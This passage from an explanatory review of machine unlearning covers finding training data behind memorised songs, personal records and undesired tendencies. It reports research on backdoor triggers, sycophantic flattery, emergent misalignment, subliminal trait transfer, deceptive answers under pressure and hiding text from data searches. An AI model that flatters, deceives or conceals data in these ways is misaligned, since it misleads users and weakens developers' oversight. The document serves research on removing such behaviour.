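Even the selective method had to delete at least half of each category to reach the modest goal of halving an ability. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) also warns that deleting a small random part of a category often does little, because the rest still influences the model. Selective deletion reduces how many examples the developer has to delete, and an exact procedure could remove the ones selected, but someone still has to find the unwanted category before selecting examples from it.

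### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues agree that deletion and behaviour control are different problems, but they would reserve "unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. They prefer words such as suppression, editing or alignment for changes in behaviour.

Yoon and colleagues argue that many requests about behaviour depend on a policy. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop helping people make bombs has to decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or the related chemistry too. Someone who wants it to forget that Paris is the capital of France has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Yoon and colleagues accept that this makes a forget set hard to write, but they consider that a secondary problem. Their main objection is that the request is about what the model should do, which the training data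 can't determine.

Triantafillou and colleagues think that a model trained without the full behaviour set can serve as the retraining standard for removing a behaviour. This works well for the mislabelled rash, because each record either has the wrong label or doesn't, so the standard is clear even before the company finds all 500. It works less well for bomb-making, because deciding which chemistry texts belong in the behaviour set is the policy choice that Yoon and colleagues describe.

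Yoon and colleagues would accept "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" as a compromise if researchers tied each term to a stated guarantee and suitable evidence, but Triantafillou and colleagues reject the similar pair "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". Deleting data may change nothing, remove one example's influence or remove a whole concept, so they find it unclear whether these terms describe what a researcher did or what happened to the model.

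Bogen and colleagues divide the field into *removal* of training data's influence and *suppression* of outputs, and warn against substituting one for the other. An output filter, for example, probably wouldn't satisfy a law that required removal.

According to Bogen and colleagues, removal applies only to separate items in a dataset. It can't target a pattern that a model has learned from many items, such as the idea of Spiderman. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of him and still miss photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, human figures and the colours red and blue might work, but it would remove far more than intended. Bogen and colleagues avoid the term "exact unlearning" because readers might think such a method can perfectly remove anything, including an idea like this.

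The three accounts describe the dampening experiment differently. Triantafillou and colleagues count corrective unlearning as a form of unlearning, because the developer uses some of the bad examples to remove the effect of all of them. The experiment isn't unlearning by Yoon and colleagues' definition, because a model retrained without the 50 identified images would keep the trigger. Bogen and colleagues would probably call it suppression, because it changes a trained model's outputs without guaranteeing that the data's influence is gone. A developer who claims to have "unlearned" a trigger should say which retrained model the result should match.

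## Finding every copy of a text or a person's data

Once a developer has decided what to remove from a model, someone has to find the training examples to delete. The search is easiest when the target is a known text or a named person. If a songwriter asks a company to remove her lyrics from its language model, the company can search its training data for them and exactly unlearn every passage it finds. Any copy it misses stays in the retain set, and the new model trains on it, as with the 100 mislabelled records that the company failed to find.

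### Three ways to search for a text

The simplest search is *exact matching*, which looks for the complete text character by character. The tool Infini-gram-mini makes this practical even for a web collection of about 9 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. However, exact matching misses a copy that has even one extra space or changed capital letter.

*N-gram matching* looks for shorter shared runs. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens, so a passage of 50 words contains 46 runs of five words. If someone changes one word in the middle, 41 of those runs survive, and a search for any shared run of five still finds the copy. But if someone changes every fifth word, none survive, although a reader would still recognise the passage. A smaller *n* catches more altered copies but also returns more unrelated text, because many short phrases are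 common. A search on tokens can also miss a match when the capitalization differs, because language models usually split "this is a string" and "THIS Is A stRing" into different tokens.

*Near-duplicate search* looks for texts that are similar overall. One common measure divides the number of n-grams two texts share by the number that appear in either:

similarity = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

where *A* and *B* are the two sets of n-grams. The 50-word passage with one changed word scores 41/51, or about 80%. But if a newspaper quotes the whole passage in an article of 1,000 words, the article and the passage score only 46/996, or less than 5%. A company that compares whole documents would therefore miss the quotation.

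It could instead compare the song with every passage of similar length and count the tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, a number called the edit distance. This method catches quotations inside longer documents, but it takes a lot of computation across a large collection. None of these searches reliably finds a translation or a paraphrase.

### Deleting the matches and retraining

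Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested how much these limits matter. The experiment had five steps:

1. They trained language models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. The models had the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and up to 2.8 billion parameters.
2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model the first 25, and checked whether it produced the other 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for 151,598 sequences.
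3. They moved a 50-token window along the training data and deleted its contents whenever it shared an n-gram with one of those sequences. With *n* = 50, this removed only exact copies. With *n* = 5, a shared run of five tokens was enough.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data.
5. They gave the new model the same 25-token openings and counted how many sequences it still completed word for word.

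The table gives the results for the model with 1.6 billion parameters:

| Shared run that triggered deletion | Training data deleted | Sequences still completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50 tokens (exact copies) | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

The other models gave similar results, completing 40% to 48% of the sequences after exact matching and 1% to 2% after the strictest filter.

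The removal in this experiment was exact, because Liu and colleagues retrained the model from scratch without the deleted text. The new model still reproduced two-fifths of the sequences. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that unlearning alone may not stop a model from producing a particular text.

The strictest filter did much better, removing nearly all the model's ability to complete the 151,598 sequences, but it deleted almost a third of the training data to do so. The sequences contain about 7.6 million tokens, or 0.02% of the training data. Most of the deleted data shared only a common phrase with the sequences.

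### Why the model could still complete the text

Some sequences survived because the training data contained near-duplicates. For example, exact matching missed another copy of a passage from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution because that copy left out a comma and wrote "state" without a capital letter.

Others survived through shorter overlaps, often from websites that fill in a template. A genealogy site has questions about where the Irish McSweeney family came from, followed by questions about its crest and coat of arms. Deleting that text leaves the same questions about families with other surnames, so the model can learn the wording from those pages and take the name "McSweeney" from the prompt.

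The remaining sequences were predictable. After the strictest filter, the model could still continue the alphabet, the ten times table and a list of US presidents with their terms of office. As the filters got stricter, a GPT-2 model trained on different data could complete a larger share of the sequences that were left, which suggests that a model doesn't need to train on a particular document to produce them.

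A company that finds a near-duplicate can add it to the forget set, but it has to decide whether a page that shares only a template belongs there. The ten times table may have no meaningful copy to delete, and nobody is likely to need the model to forget it.

Liu and colleagues looked for close neighbours of randomly chosen sequences, but checked only a few because the search was so resource-intensive. They found neighbours for every sequence they checked, and no case in which the model seemed to have composed the missing text creatively.

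The 40% figure probably doesn't apply to songs or novels. Liu and colleagues tested only the beginnings of web pages, where standard wording is common, and many of the surviving examples they print come from study guides, slide presentations and other templates. Their models were also small by current standards. The result shows that deleting exact copies can fail, but it doesn't show how often that would happen for the songwriter.

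Someone could also deliberately hide a text from the search. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on up to 2,000 damaged versions of a short text that the models were very unlikely to have seen. In one test, they replaced about half the tokens of a social media post with random ones, and even the smallest model, with 500 million parameters, learned to reproduce the original exactly. Randomly changing the case of letters also worked for many models, but cutting a text into 25-token pieces mostly failed. A company that searched these training sets for long matching runs could conclude that the text wasn't there.

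### From a song to a list of documents

*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies the songwriter's problem under the name *forget set curation*, which means turning a request such as "stop reproducing this song" into a list of data to remove. The paper's benchmark, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, mostly from the free library Project Gutenberg.

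They first measured how widely the works had spread in a collection of text used late in training the Olmo 3 language models. Matches to Rick Astley's *Never Gonna Give You Up* appeared in at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics pages, these included a computer program containing the lyrics, a news report about a flash mob, an answer on a programming forum and a review of a sandwich. Passages of at least 25 words that also appeared in the collection covered 56% of the song, and passages of at least five words covered 94%.

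Those figures could be too low, because Jha and colleagues counted only exact matches. They could also be too high, because some short matches have nothing to do with the song. About a fifth of the words in *Red Terror* by The Weeknd matched text in a collection older than the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Deleting the poem would remove text that the songwriter didn't write.

A song's lyrics can also spread quickly. Morgan Wallen released *Smile* on the last day of 2024. A collection of web pages from January 2025 contained all of its lyrics in runs of at least 50 words, some of which appeared at least 10,000 times.

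After the company finds a quotation in a news report, it still has to decide how much to delete. Removing the whole report would also remove the news in it. The company could cut only the quoted lines, much as Liu and colleagues deleted individual windows, but it would need to store the edited document and retrain on it. It would also have to decide whether a quotation that the newspaper was entitled to print belongs in the forget set.

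### Selecting the data in CleanSlate

To test different ways of selecting data, Jha and colleagues divided each work into overlapping passages of 200 characters. They gave a model the first 100 characters of a passage and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 100 exactly. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

*p* = *p*(first token) × *p*(second token) × … × *p*(last token),

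where each probability takes the preceding text into account. They counted a passage as reproducible if *p* was at least 0.001. For a continuation of 25 tokens, this requires an average probability of about 76% per token.

Jha and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they chose 50 works of which it could reproduce at least 5% of the passages, except for one model that had only 38 such works. They then compared four sources of forget data. Two used a keyword search, which ranks passages by the words they share with the requested work, on different collections of training text. The third found the longest exact matches. The fourth was *evaluation-aware* and used the requested works' own text, divided into the same passages as the test. A real company wouldn't normally know how someone would test its model, so they included this source to see what happens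 when no search is needed.

They passed each selection to SimNPO, an approximate unlearning method that adjusts the weights to make the selected text less likely. The table gives averages over the six models. The ideal result is 100% in the first column of figures and 0% in the second.

| How they selected the forget data | Fewer reproducible passages, requested works | Fewer reproducible passages, other works | Change in general ability, percentage points |
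|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword search, earlier training text | 21.4% | 23.4% | −0.5 |
| Keyword search, later training text | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.0 |
| Longest exact matches, later training text | 21.6% | 26.2% | −0.4 |
| Evaluation-aware | 99.4% | 86.3% | −5.5 |

On average, all three searches reduced the reproduction of other works more than of the requested works. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they removed 17% to 29% of the reproducible passages from the requested works and 51% to 56% from works nobody had asked to remove. The evaluation-aware selection almost completely suppressed the requested works, but it also suppressed most of the others and lowered Llama's score on difficult reasoning problems by 37.6 percentage points.

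Jha and colleagues also wanted the models to keep factual knowledge about the works, such as where Harry Potter sleeps at the Dursleys' house. They wrote 12,088 questions to test this. Evaluation-aware selection lowered accuracy on these questions by an average of 6.5 percentage points, and by 21.9 points for one model.

The weak results in the table depend partly on the unlearning method, SimNPO, so they don't prove that the searches found too few copies. Jha and colleagues gave the same forget data to different unlearning methods, using three of the models. With data from the first keyword search, SimNPO removed 10.5% of the reproducible passages from the requested works, while another method, UNDIAL, removed 98.2%. UNDIAL also removed 83.5% of the reproducible passages from other works. The searches also produced different amounts of data, so the models received different amounts of further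 training.

All the unlearning methods in CleanSlate are approximate, so its results don't measure exact removal. Exact removal would affect other songs only by taking away what the deleted passages had taught the model. Some of the damage to other works could therefore come from how the approximate methods adjust the model's weights, rather than from which data was chosen for removal.

For four of the six models, Jha and colleagues searched collections that weren't the developers' own training sets. An approximate method can use text from those collections as examples of what to suppress, but exact unlearning can delete only data the model was trained on. Even for the two Olmo models, one of the collections was a sample of only about 11% of the full pretraining data.

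The benchmark's test can also wrongly indicate that a song is in the training data. The Weeknd released *Drive* after the developers had finished collecting data for two of the models, yet both gave high probabilities to parts of its chorus. The chorus is so repetitive that the opening in the prompt makes the next lines easy to predict. A match with a document also doesn't prove that the model learned the song from that document. Proving that would require estimating the document's causal influence.

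### Searching for a person

A customer database is much easier to search than the web. In *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026), for instance, every training example carries an identifier for the person it describes. When someone asks for deletion, the company can use the identifier to find their entry. If the company has given the same person two identifiers, it still has to connect them, as with the patient whose record arrived from two hospitals.

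Suppose the patient's data are also in a collection of web pages. She has written about her illness under a username, a local newspaper has misspelled her name, and a friend has mentioned her only as "my sister-in-law". Another website has quoted the friend. A search for the patient's name would find none of these pages, though it might return pages about other people with the same name.

The methods that work for songs are also less useful here. The songwriter can supply several hundred words to search for, but the patient may have only a name, an address and a few facts. Jha and colleagues ignored matches shorter than five words because so many occur by coincidence, and most names are shorter than that. Near-duplicate search needs an original text to compare with, which may not exist for a fact that different people have described in their own words.

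Combining details can narrow the search. A page with the patient's surname, town and diagnosis is more likely to be about her than one with only her surname. But each extra requirement also excludes pages that mention only some of the details, and someone has to read the uncertain matches. To confirm that the username is hers, the company might have to ask her for personal information it doesn't already have.

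The patient can't easily write the list herself, because she doesn't know which facts the model learned. She might leave out a fact that the model can reveal or include one it never learned. Kim and colleagues call this mismatch between a request and what the model learned *forget-set misalignment*. As explained earlier, only the omission matters under exact unlearning.

Kim and colleagues propose finding the facts by questioning the model:

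1. Give the model only the person's name and ask what it knows.
2. Break the answer into separate facts, such as the person, "university" and the name of the university.
3. Use those facts to ask for more. If the model names a book that the person wrote, ask when it came out.
4. Turn each fact into a question, ask it several times, and discard the fact if the answers contradict one another too much.

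On TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, they used the resulting questions and answers as the forget set for gradient ascent. The average probability of the answers to be removed fell from 0.99 to 0.37. Using the original training questions lowered it slightly further, to 0.30, while a simpler forget set, made by asking a model to recall facts freely, lowered it only to 0.54. Their method did less damage than the original questions to answers about authors they wanted to keep, whose probability fell to 0.62 rather than 0.33.

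This produces a list of facts, whereas exact unlearning needs a list of training examples. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, getting a fact from the model doesn't establish which document taught it. They also keep false claims that the model repeats consistently, because a user would still see them, but such claims might not appear in any document. A company that still has its training data could search it for the answers, but it would face the same misspellings and indirect references as before. It would also miss anything the questions didn't draw out.

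### Unlearning without keeping the forget set

Methods designed to unlearn without a forget set may still require a search for the data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* describes one called RELOAD, which is meant to let a company erase a patient's record as soon as she asks, even if it won't update the model for several months. Most unlearning methods need the record during the update, so the company has to keep it until then.

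RELOAD relies on a gradient that the company saves at the end of training. The gradient of the total error on all the data, *D*, is the sum of the gradients for the individual records. The company can therefore calculate the contribution of the deleted records, *S*, by subtraction:

gradient for *S* = gradient for *D* − gradient for *D* ∖ *S*.

If the saved gradient for one weight is 10 and the remaining records account for 7, the deleted records account for 3. The company uses these differences to change the weights in the direction that increases the error on the deleted records. It then resets the weights that seem most closely tied to those records and trains the model further on the retain set.

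The subtraction is exact if the company calculates both gradients at the same weights. The rest of the method is approximate, because changing the weights and resetting may leave some of the deleted records' influence behind.

RELOAD also doesn't remove the need to find the data. To calculate the second gradient, the company needs a retain set that leaves out the patient's records, so it must already know which ones are hers. RELOAD lets the company discard the forget set after identifying it, which solves a storage problem but doesn't make the search easier.

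### What to record before training

A company can make later searches much easier by planning for them. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) does this for settings such as clinical studies, where researchers know that some patients may withdraw. The model has an external memory with a separate entry for each training example, and when a patient withdraws, the researchers delete that patient's entry. As with removing an expert from FlexOlmo, this is exact only if the rest of the model learned nothing from the deleted data.

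Even with an ordinary model, the company can give each person one identifier, attach it to all of that person's records, and note which shard or training step used each record. It can then find the patient's records with a single lookup and know what to retrain. If the company didn't link her two hospital records before training, it would have to match them later by names and dates, which may no longer agree if one hospital has corrected a spelling. Radić and colleagues similarly conclude that deleting data from the model itself may require information that ordinary training throws away.

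For text from the web, the company could keep a searchable copy of the training data, the source of each document and a list of near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues suggest treating a group of similar passages as one unit when asking whether a text was in the training data. If the company made these groups before training, it could use a request about one copy of a song to find the others. Using the groups only for search wouldn't affect the training algorithm, but using them to assign documents to shards could, because deleting one document might change the groups. Kuo and colleagues object to clustering for this reason.

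These records also create a privacy risk. An index that connects a patient's username, her misspelled name and her friend's posts would be a detailed file about her, which the company would have to protect and eventually delete. Keeping such an index may be reasonable for customers who already have accounts, but extending it to everyone mentioned on the web would mean identifying millions of people in advance so that a few could later request deletion.

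## Finding the data behind an undesired tendency

A company searching its training data for a song or a person has some words to look for, but a *tendency*, a disposition that shows across many situations, may not be tied to any particular words. Suppose the company's medical chatbot flatters its users. It agrees with a patient who says that antibiotics cure colds, although it gives the right answer to anyone who asks neutrally. To remove the flattery by exact unlearning, the company must first decide which training examples to delete.

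The flattery could have come from any of these sources:

- **Examples that show it.** The training data contain conversations in which an assistant agrees with mistaken users.
- **Examples that cause it without showing it.** The company trained on data about something else, and the flattery appeared as a side effect.
- **The training objective.** The company rewarded the model for answers that users rated highly, and users gave high ratings to answers that agreed with them.

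Exact unlearning can't remove a tendency that comes from the training objective. The definition compares the unlearned model with *A*(*D* ∖ *S*), which uses the same training algorithm *A*, and the objective is part of *A*. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model writes answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. A company could delete every flattering answer from its logs, but a model retrained under the same rule could write new ones and score well for them.

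*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a milder example. Language models often become wordy after training on people's choices between pairs of answers, because people tend to prefer the longer one. Each choice may accurately record someone's preference, so there may be no bad example to delete. The remedies in the paper include stopping training earlier and improving the model that predicts people's preferences, both of which change *A* but not *D*.

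Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because it involves specific, identifiable records. They argue that a model's values emerge from its broader knowledge and capabilities, so removing selected knowledge can't reliably correct them. That seems right for tendencies that come from the training objective, but too pessimistic for some that come from the data, since researchers have weakened several of these by deleting examples and retraining.

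### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers produced the same effect with wrong medical advice and with records of models cheating to earn rewards. Harmless versions of the same kinds of data didn't have a comparable effect. The effect also disappeared when the training data explained that the flawed code was for educational purposes, so a filter that inspected only the code would miss context that helps determine whether the effect occurs.

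Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. They asked it 44 questions and collected ten answers to each. Some questions asked for advice, such as how to put out a pan of burning oil, and others asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 9 for how well it fitted human values, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. The original model gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time. After the fine-tuning, about 45% of its answers were misaligned. All the Qwen and Llama models they tried also became misaligned.

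The size of the effect depends on the data. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on an equal mix of flawed and sound code, and the model scored only about 1 out of 100 on a measure of how "evil" its answers were.

A filter for text in which an assistant seeks to rule the world would flag nothing in a file of career advice. A filter for harmful advice would do much better. WildGuard, a classifier that detects unsafe questions and answers, flagged all of Paulo and colleagues' training examples. But the company knows only how its model behaves, so it has no particular reason to suspect the career advice. It may also be unable to recognise the bad examples by reading them, especially if they contain subtle security flaws or arithmetic mistakes.

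One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning on the bad advice strengthens a harmful "persona" that the model had already learned during pretraining. If so, deleting either the bad advice or the pretraining text that taught the persona might remove the tendency. The company would then have a choice of forget sets, and the definition of exact unlearning gives no reason to prefer either.

### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

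Cloud and others reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
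3. Throw away any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Take a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", and fine-tune it on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal and count how often it mentions cats.

Nief and colleagues repeated this with other animals. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning, and in up to 50.4% after fine-tuning on lists from a teacher that favored wolves.

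No filter that checks content could catch these lists, since the experiment already discards everything except numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that even if a developer noticed the behaviour and correctly traced it to the lists, it still wouldn't be clear how the numbers were related to the behaviour.

The effect appears only under fairly narrow conditions. The teacher and student must share a base model. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which adds small trainable modules to frozen weights. The effect was weak or absent when the modules were too small or too large, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the short instruction placed before each conversation. With the LoRA setting that gave 50.4%, the student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers when they left out the instruction it had seen in training. They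 found no effect for dolphins, or in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method worked in only one of four models and failed to transmit a more complex idea, "AI is superior to humans".

The student may also learn the teacher's topic without learning the teacher's attitude towards it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026) compared students of teachers that loved a subject with students of teachers that hated it. The original model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8% of its answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 39% for students of cat-hating ones. The attitude did seem to matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

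Flattery and deception are more complex than an interest in cats, so these experiments give only weak evidence that ordinary training data would pass them on this way. The risk is more plausible when a company trains a model on text written by another copy of the same model. Recording which model wrote each dataset would let the company delete the whole dataset without finding the signal in it. Those records wouldn't cover every way a trait can spread, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites work in which a hidden trait passed to a model through the selection of its training data.

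### Estimating influence without retraining

When reading the data isn't enough, the company can try *training-data attribution*, which estimates which training examples caused a behaviour. Let φ(*f*) be a number that measures the tendency in a model *f*, such as the share of patients' mistaken claims that it endorses. The influence of a training example *z* is

influence(*z*) = E[φ(*f*), with *f* trained on *D*] − E[φ(*f*), with *f* trained on *D* without *z*],

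where E is the average over the randomness in training. If φ measures accuracy on *z* itself, this is the memorisation score described earlier. Triantafillou and colleagues use the term *cross-influence* for the effect of one example on the model's prediction for another.

Measuring influence directly would require a new set of training runs for every example. *Influence functions* estimate it from a single trained model by calculating how the weights would shift if one example counted slightly more. Let θ be the model's weights, *L*(θ) its total error on the training data and ℓ(*z*, θ) its error on the example *z*. Suppose training gives *z* a small extra weight ε. At the best setting of the weights, the total error has no slope in any direction, so

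∇*L*(θ) + ε∇ℓ(*z*, θ) = 0.

The symbol ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

*H* · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(*z*, θ) = 0,

where *H*, called the Hessian, records how the slope of the total error changes as each weight moves. Solving for dθ/dε and applying the chain rule gives the effect on the tendency:

dφ/dε = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, θ).

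Leaving *z* out corresponds to ε = −1, so dφ/dε is also the estimate of its influence.

The running example of the mean shows how this can go wrong. The mean of 30, 40 and 80 is the value of θ that minimises the total of ½(θ − *z*)² over the three records. At θ = 50, the gradient for the record 80 is −30 and *H* is 3, so its estimated influence on the mean is 30/3 = 10. Retraining without that record gives a mean of 35, so the true influence is 15. The estimate is too low because *H* still counts the deleted record. For one record among 10,000, this error would be only about 0.01%.

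The errors are larger for neural networks. The derivation assumes that training reached the best possible weights, which it usually doesn't. *H* also has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights, so developers have to approximate it. Paulo and colleagues considered only the weights in the LoRA modules and compressed the gradients into fewer numbers. They also tried leaving out *H* and comparing the directions of the gradients, which worked almost as well.

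Influence scores can also mislead when many examples teach the same thing. Each example may score near zero because the others would teach the tendency even if it were removed, as with the memorisation scores of duplicated records. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not capture how examples interact.

Influence functions also often pick out examples that merely resemble the test question. Kowal and colleagues tested them on a fine-tuned model's violent answer to a question about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The groups of training data ranked most influential concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. Kowal and colleagues got more relevant results by measuring influence on a sign of the tendency inside the model instead of on the words of one answer. The top groups then concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

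### Persona vectors

The internal sign was a *persona vector*, which Chen, Arditi and others introduced in 2025. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery. One way to find one is to average the activations for answers that show the trait and subtract the average for answers that don't.

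Chen and others used persona vectors to predict which training data would change a model's character. For a question *x* with the training answer *y*, they also get the model's own answer, *y*′, and calculate

**v** · [**a**(*x*, *y*) − **a**(*x*, *y*′)],

where **v** is the persona vector and **a** gives the activations for a question and answer. If the training answer scores 8 in the direction of flattery and the model's own answer scores 3, the result is 5, so training on the example should make the model more flattering. If both score 8, the result is 0, because the model would already have flattered the user as much.

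Kowal and colleagues show that this score roughly approximates an influence function, with much less computation. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions, which also require preparing *H*⁻¹ in advance. The company can also calculate persona scores before training, so it can check the data without first making a bad model.

Some of these directions form long before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed the vectors for evil and flattery through pretraining and found that most of the change occurred early. A company that starts from a downloaded model may therefore find examples that strengthen a trait but have no access to the pretraining text that first produced it.

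### Whether deleting the flagged examples works

Attribution helps with unlearning only if retraining without the flagged examples removes the tendency. Paulo and colleagues tested this by removing a fifth of the career advice and fine-tuning again, with 12 training runs for each version. The original misalignment rate was about 45%.

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
|---|---:|
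| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |

Removing the fifth of the data that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. The influence scores therefore contained information that the harmfulness ratings lacked, but deleting the fifth with the worst influence scores still left most of the misalignment.

The rest of the advice was enough to make the model misaligned. When Paulo and colleagues trained the model on only a random 5% of the examples, about 295, it became slightly more misaligned than when they trained it on all of them. As with the planted triggers described earlier, the number of bad examples that remain may matter more than the share the company finds. If 295 were also enough in a larger and more varied dataset, which this experiment didn't test, the company would have to find over 95%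 of the 5,900 bad examples.

The search would also have to be repeated for each model, because the most influential examples differed between models. Filtering OLMo's data by another model's scores generally worked less well than filtering it by OLMo's own. Paulo and colleagues couldn't find a good explanation for why some examples had more influence. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by those qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence.

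In Kowal and colleagues' experiments, persona scores did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice, but were less reliable when the data were mathematics solutions with mistakes. A simpler version that ignores the model's own answer sometimes failed to find the harmful solutions at all.

That simpler version worked best on a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When Kowal and colleagues trained on only the 5% of conversations with the safest scores, the model still scored 67 for following instructions, and its "evil" score rose only to 0.8. However, this meant discarding the other 95% of the data.

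### A harmful tendency traced to its data

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) provides the best evidence that a company can locate the data behind a tendency. It studies OLMo 2, whose developers published their training data and intermediate checkpoints. In the last training stage the paper considers, the model learned from 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Before this stage, the model refused harmful requests almost every time. Afterwards, it still refused them on their own, but complied with 7.63% of them if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

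Nobody had planted this tendency, and Xiao and Aranguri didn't know about it when they began. They used differences in activations to compare the changes in the model's answers with what each training pair encouraged, then grouped similar results. One group linked harmful requests that the model had started to accept with pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. A person still had to recognise which groups mattered.

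Xiao and Aranguri then ranked all the pairs by how likely they were to have caused the tendency, removed the highest-ranked ones and repeated the training stage. This exactly unlearns the removed pairs from that stage. The table compares ways of ranking them and shows how often the new model complied:

| How they ranked the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
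| At random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| A language model rated toxicity | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |
| Similarity of gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Similarity of activations | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |

Removing 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced the tendency by 63% without lowering the model's scores in mathematics or instruction following. Ranking the pairs by activations cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the language model's ratings.

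The tendency was easier to trace than emergent misalignment because it was visible in the data. Checking the answers for toxicity with a language model worked nearly as well as using the activations. The retrained model still complied more often than it had before this stage of training. Some responsible pairs may have remained in the data, or learning to follow instructions more closely may have contributed.

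The researchers got the best result by filtering the data by source. The developers had collected the answers from 20 language models, and four of these had supplied an unusually large share of the suspicious ones. Removing every pair with a preferred answer from those four reduced the compliance rate to 1.17%. This suggests that a company should record the source of each answer, since deleting a whole source can catch bad examples that a search would miss. The result covers only one tendency in one family of models, and most developers don't release the data that outsiders would need to repeat it elsewhere.

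### Filtering before training

A company can also look for such examples before it trains the model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a language model to predict what bad behaviour a dataset might cause, removes the examples that seem responsible, and repeats this until the model predicts no more bad behaviour than it would for harmless data. On a collection of real chatbot conversations, this method led to the least added misalignment on a multiple-choice test for three of four models, and tied with an ordinary classifier on the fourth. The filter looks for the behaviour that was forecast, so the method depends on the forecast being correct.

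Other researchers have filtered the much larger datasets used for pretraining. Paulo and colleagues cite two such studies, *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien and others and *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* by Rathi and Radford. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering pretraining data can build safeguards that resist tampering, even in models that anyone can download. Exact unlearning of the filtered text would have to match a model that never trained on it, so this result is encouraging for exact removal.

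Both studies aim to control what a model can do, though, not how it tends to behave. Text that teaches a dangerous skill usually has a recognisable subject, but flattery can appear in a conversation about anything, and the results on emergent misalignment suggest that the data responsible for it needn't contain flattery. Success at removing a capability is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would remove a tendency.

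### Training against the behaviour itself

The company could instead give up the search and change how the model behaves. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, do this using only the model's own answers. They count an answer as deceptive if the model asserts something that it contradicts when asked neutrally. Their method builds a forget set as follows:

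1. Ask the model a factual question neutrally.
2. Ask it again under pressure, for example with an instruction to please the user and a user who suggests a wrong answer.
3. Keep the pair of answers only if the neutral answer is right and the answer under pressure asserts the falsehood.

This forget set differs from those in exact unlearning because its examples were never in the training data. Deleting them would leave *D* unchanged, so there is no *A*(*D* ∖ *S*) to match. The goal is a model that answers under pressure the way the original model answered without pressure. Such a model may behave well, but the method guarantees nothing about the influence of any training example.

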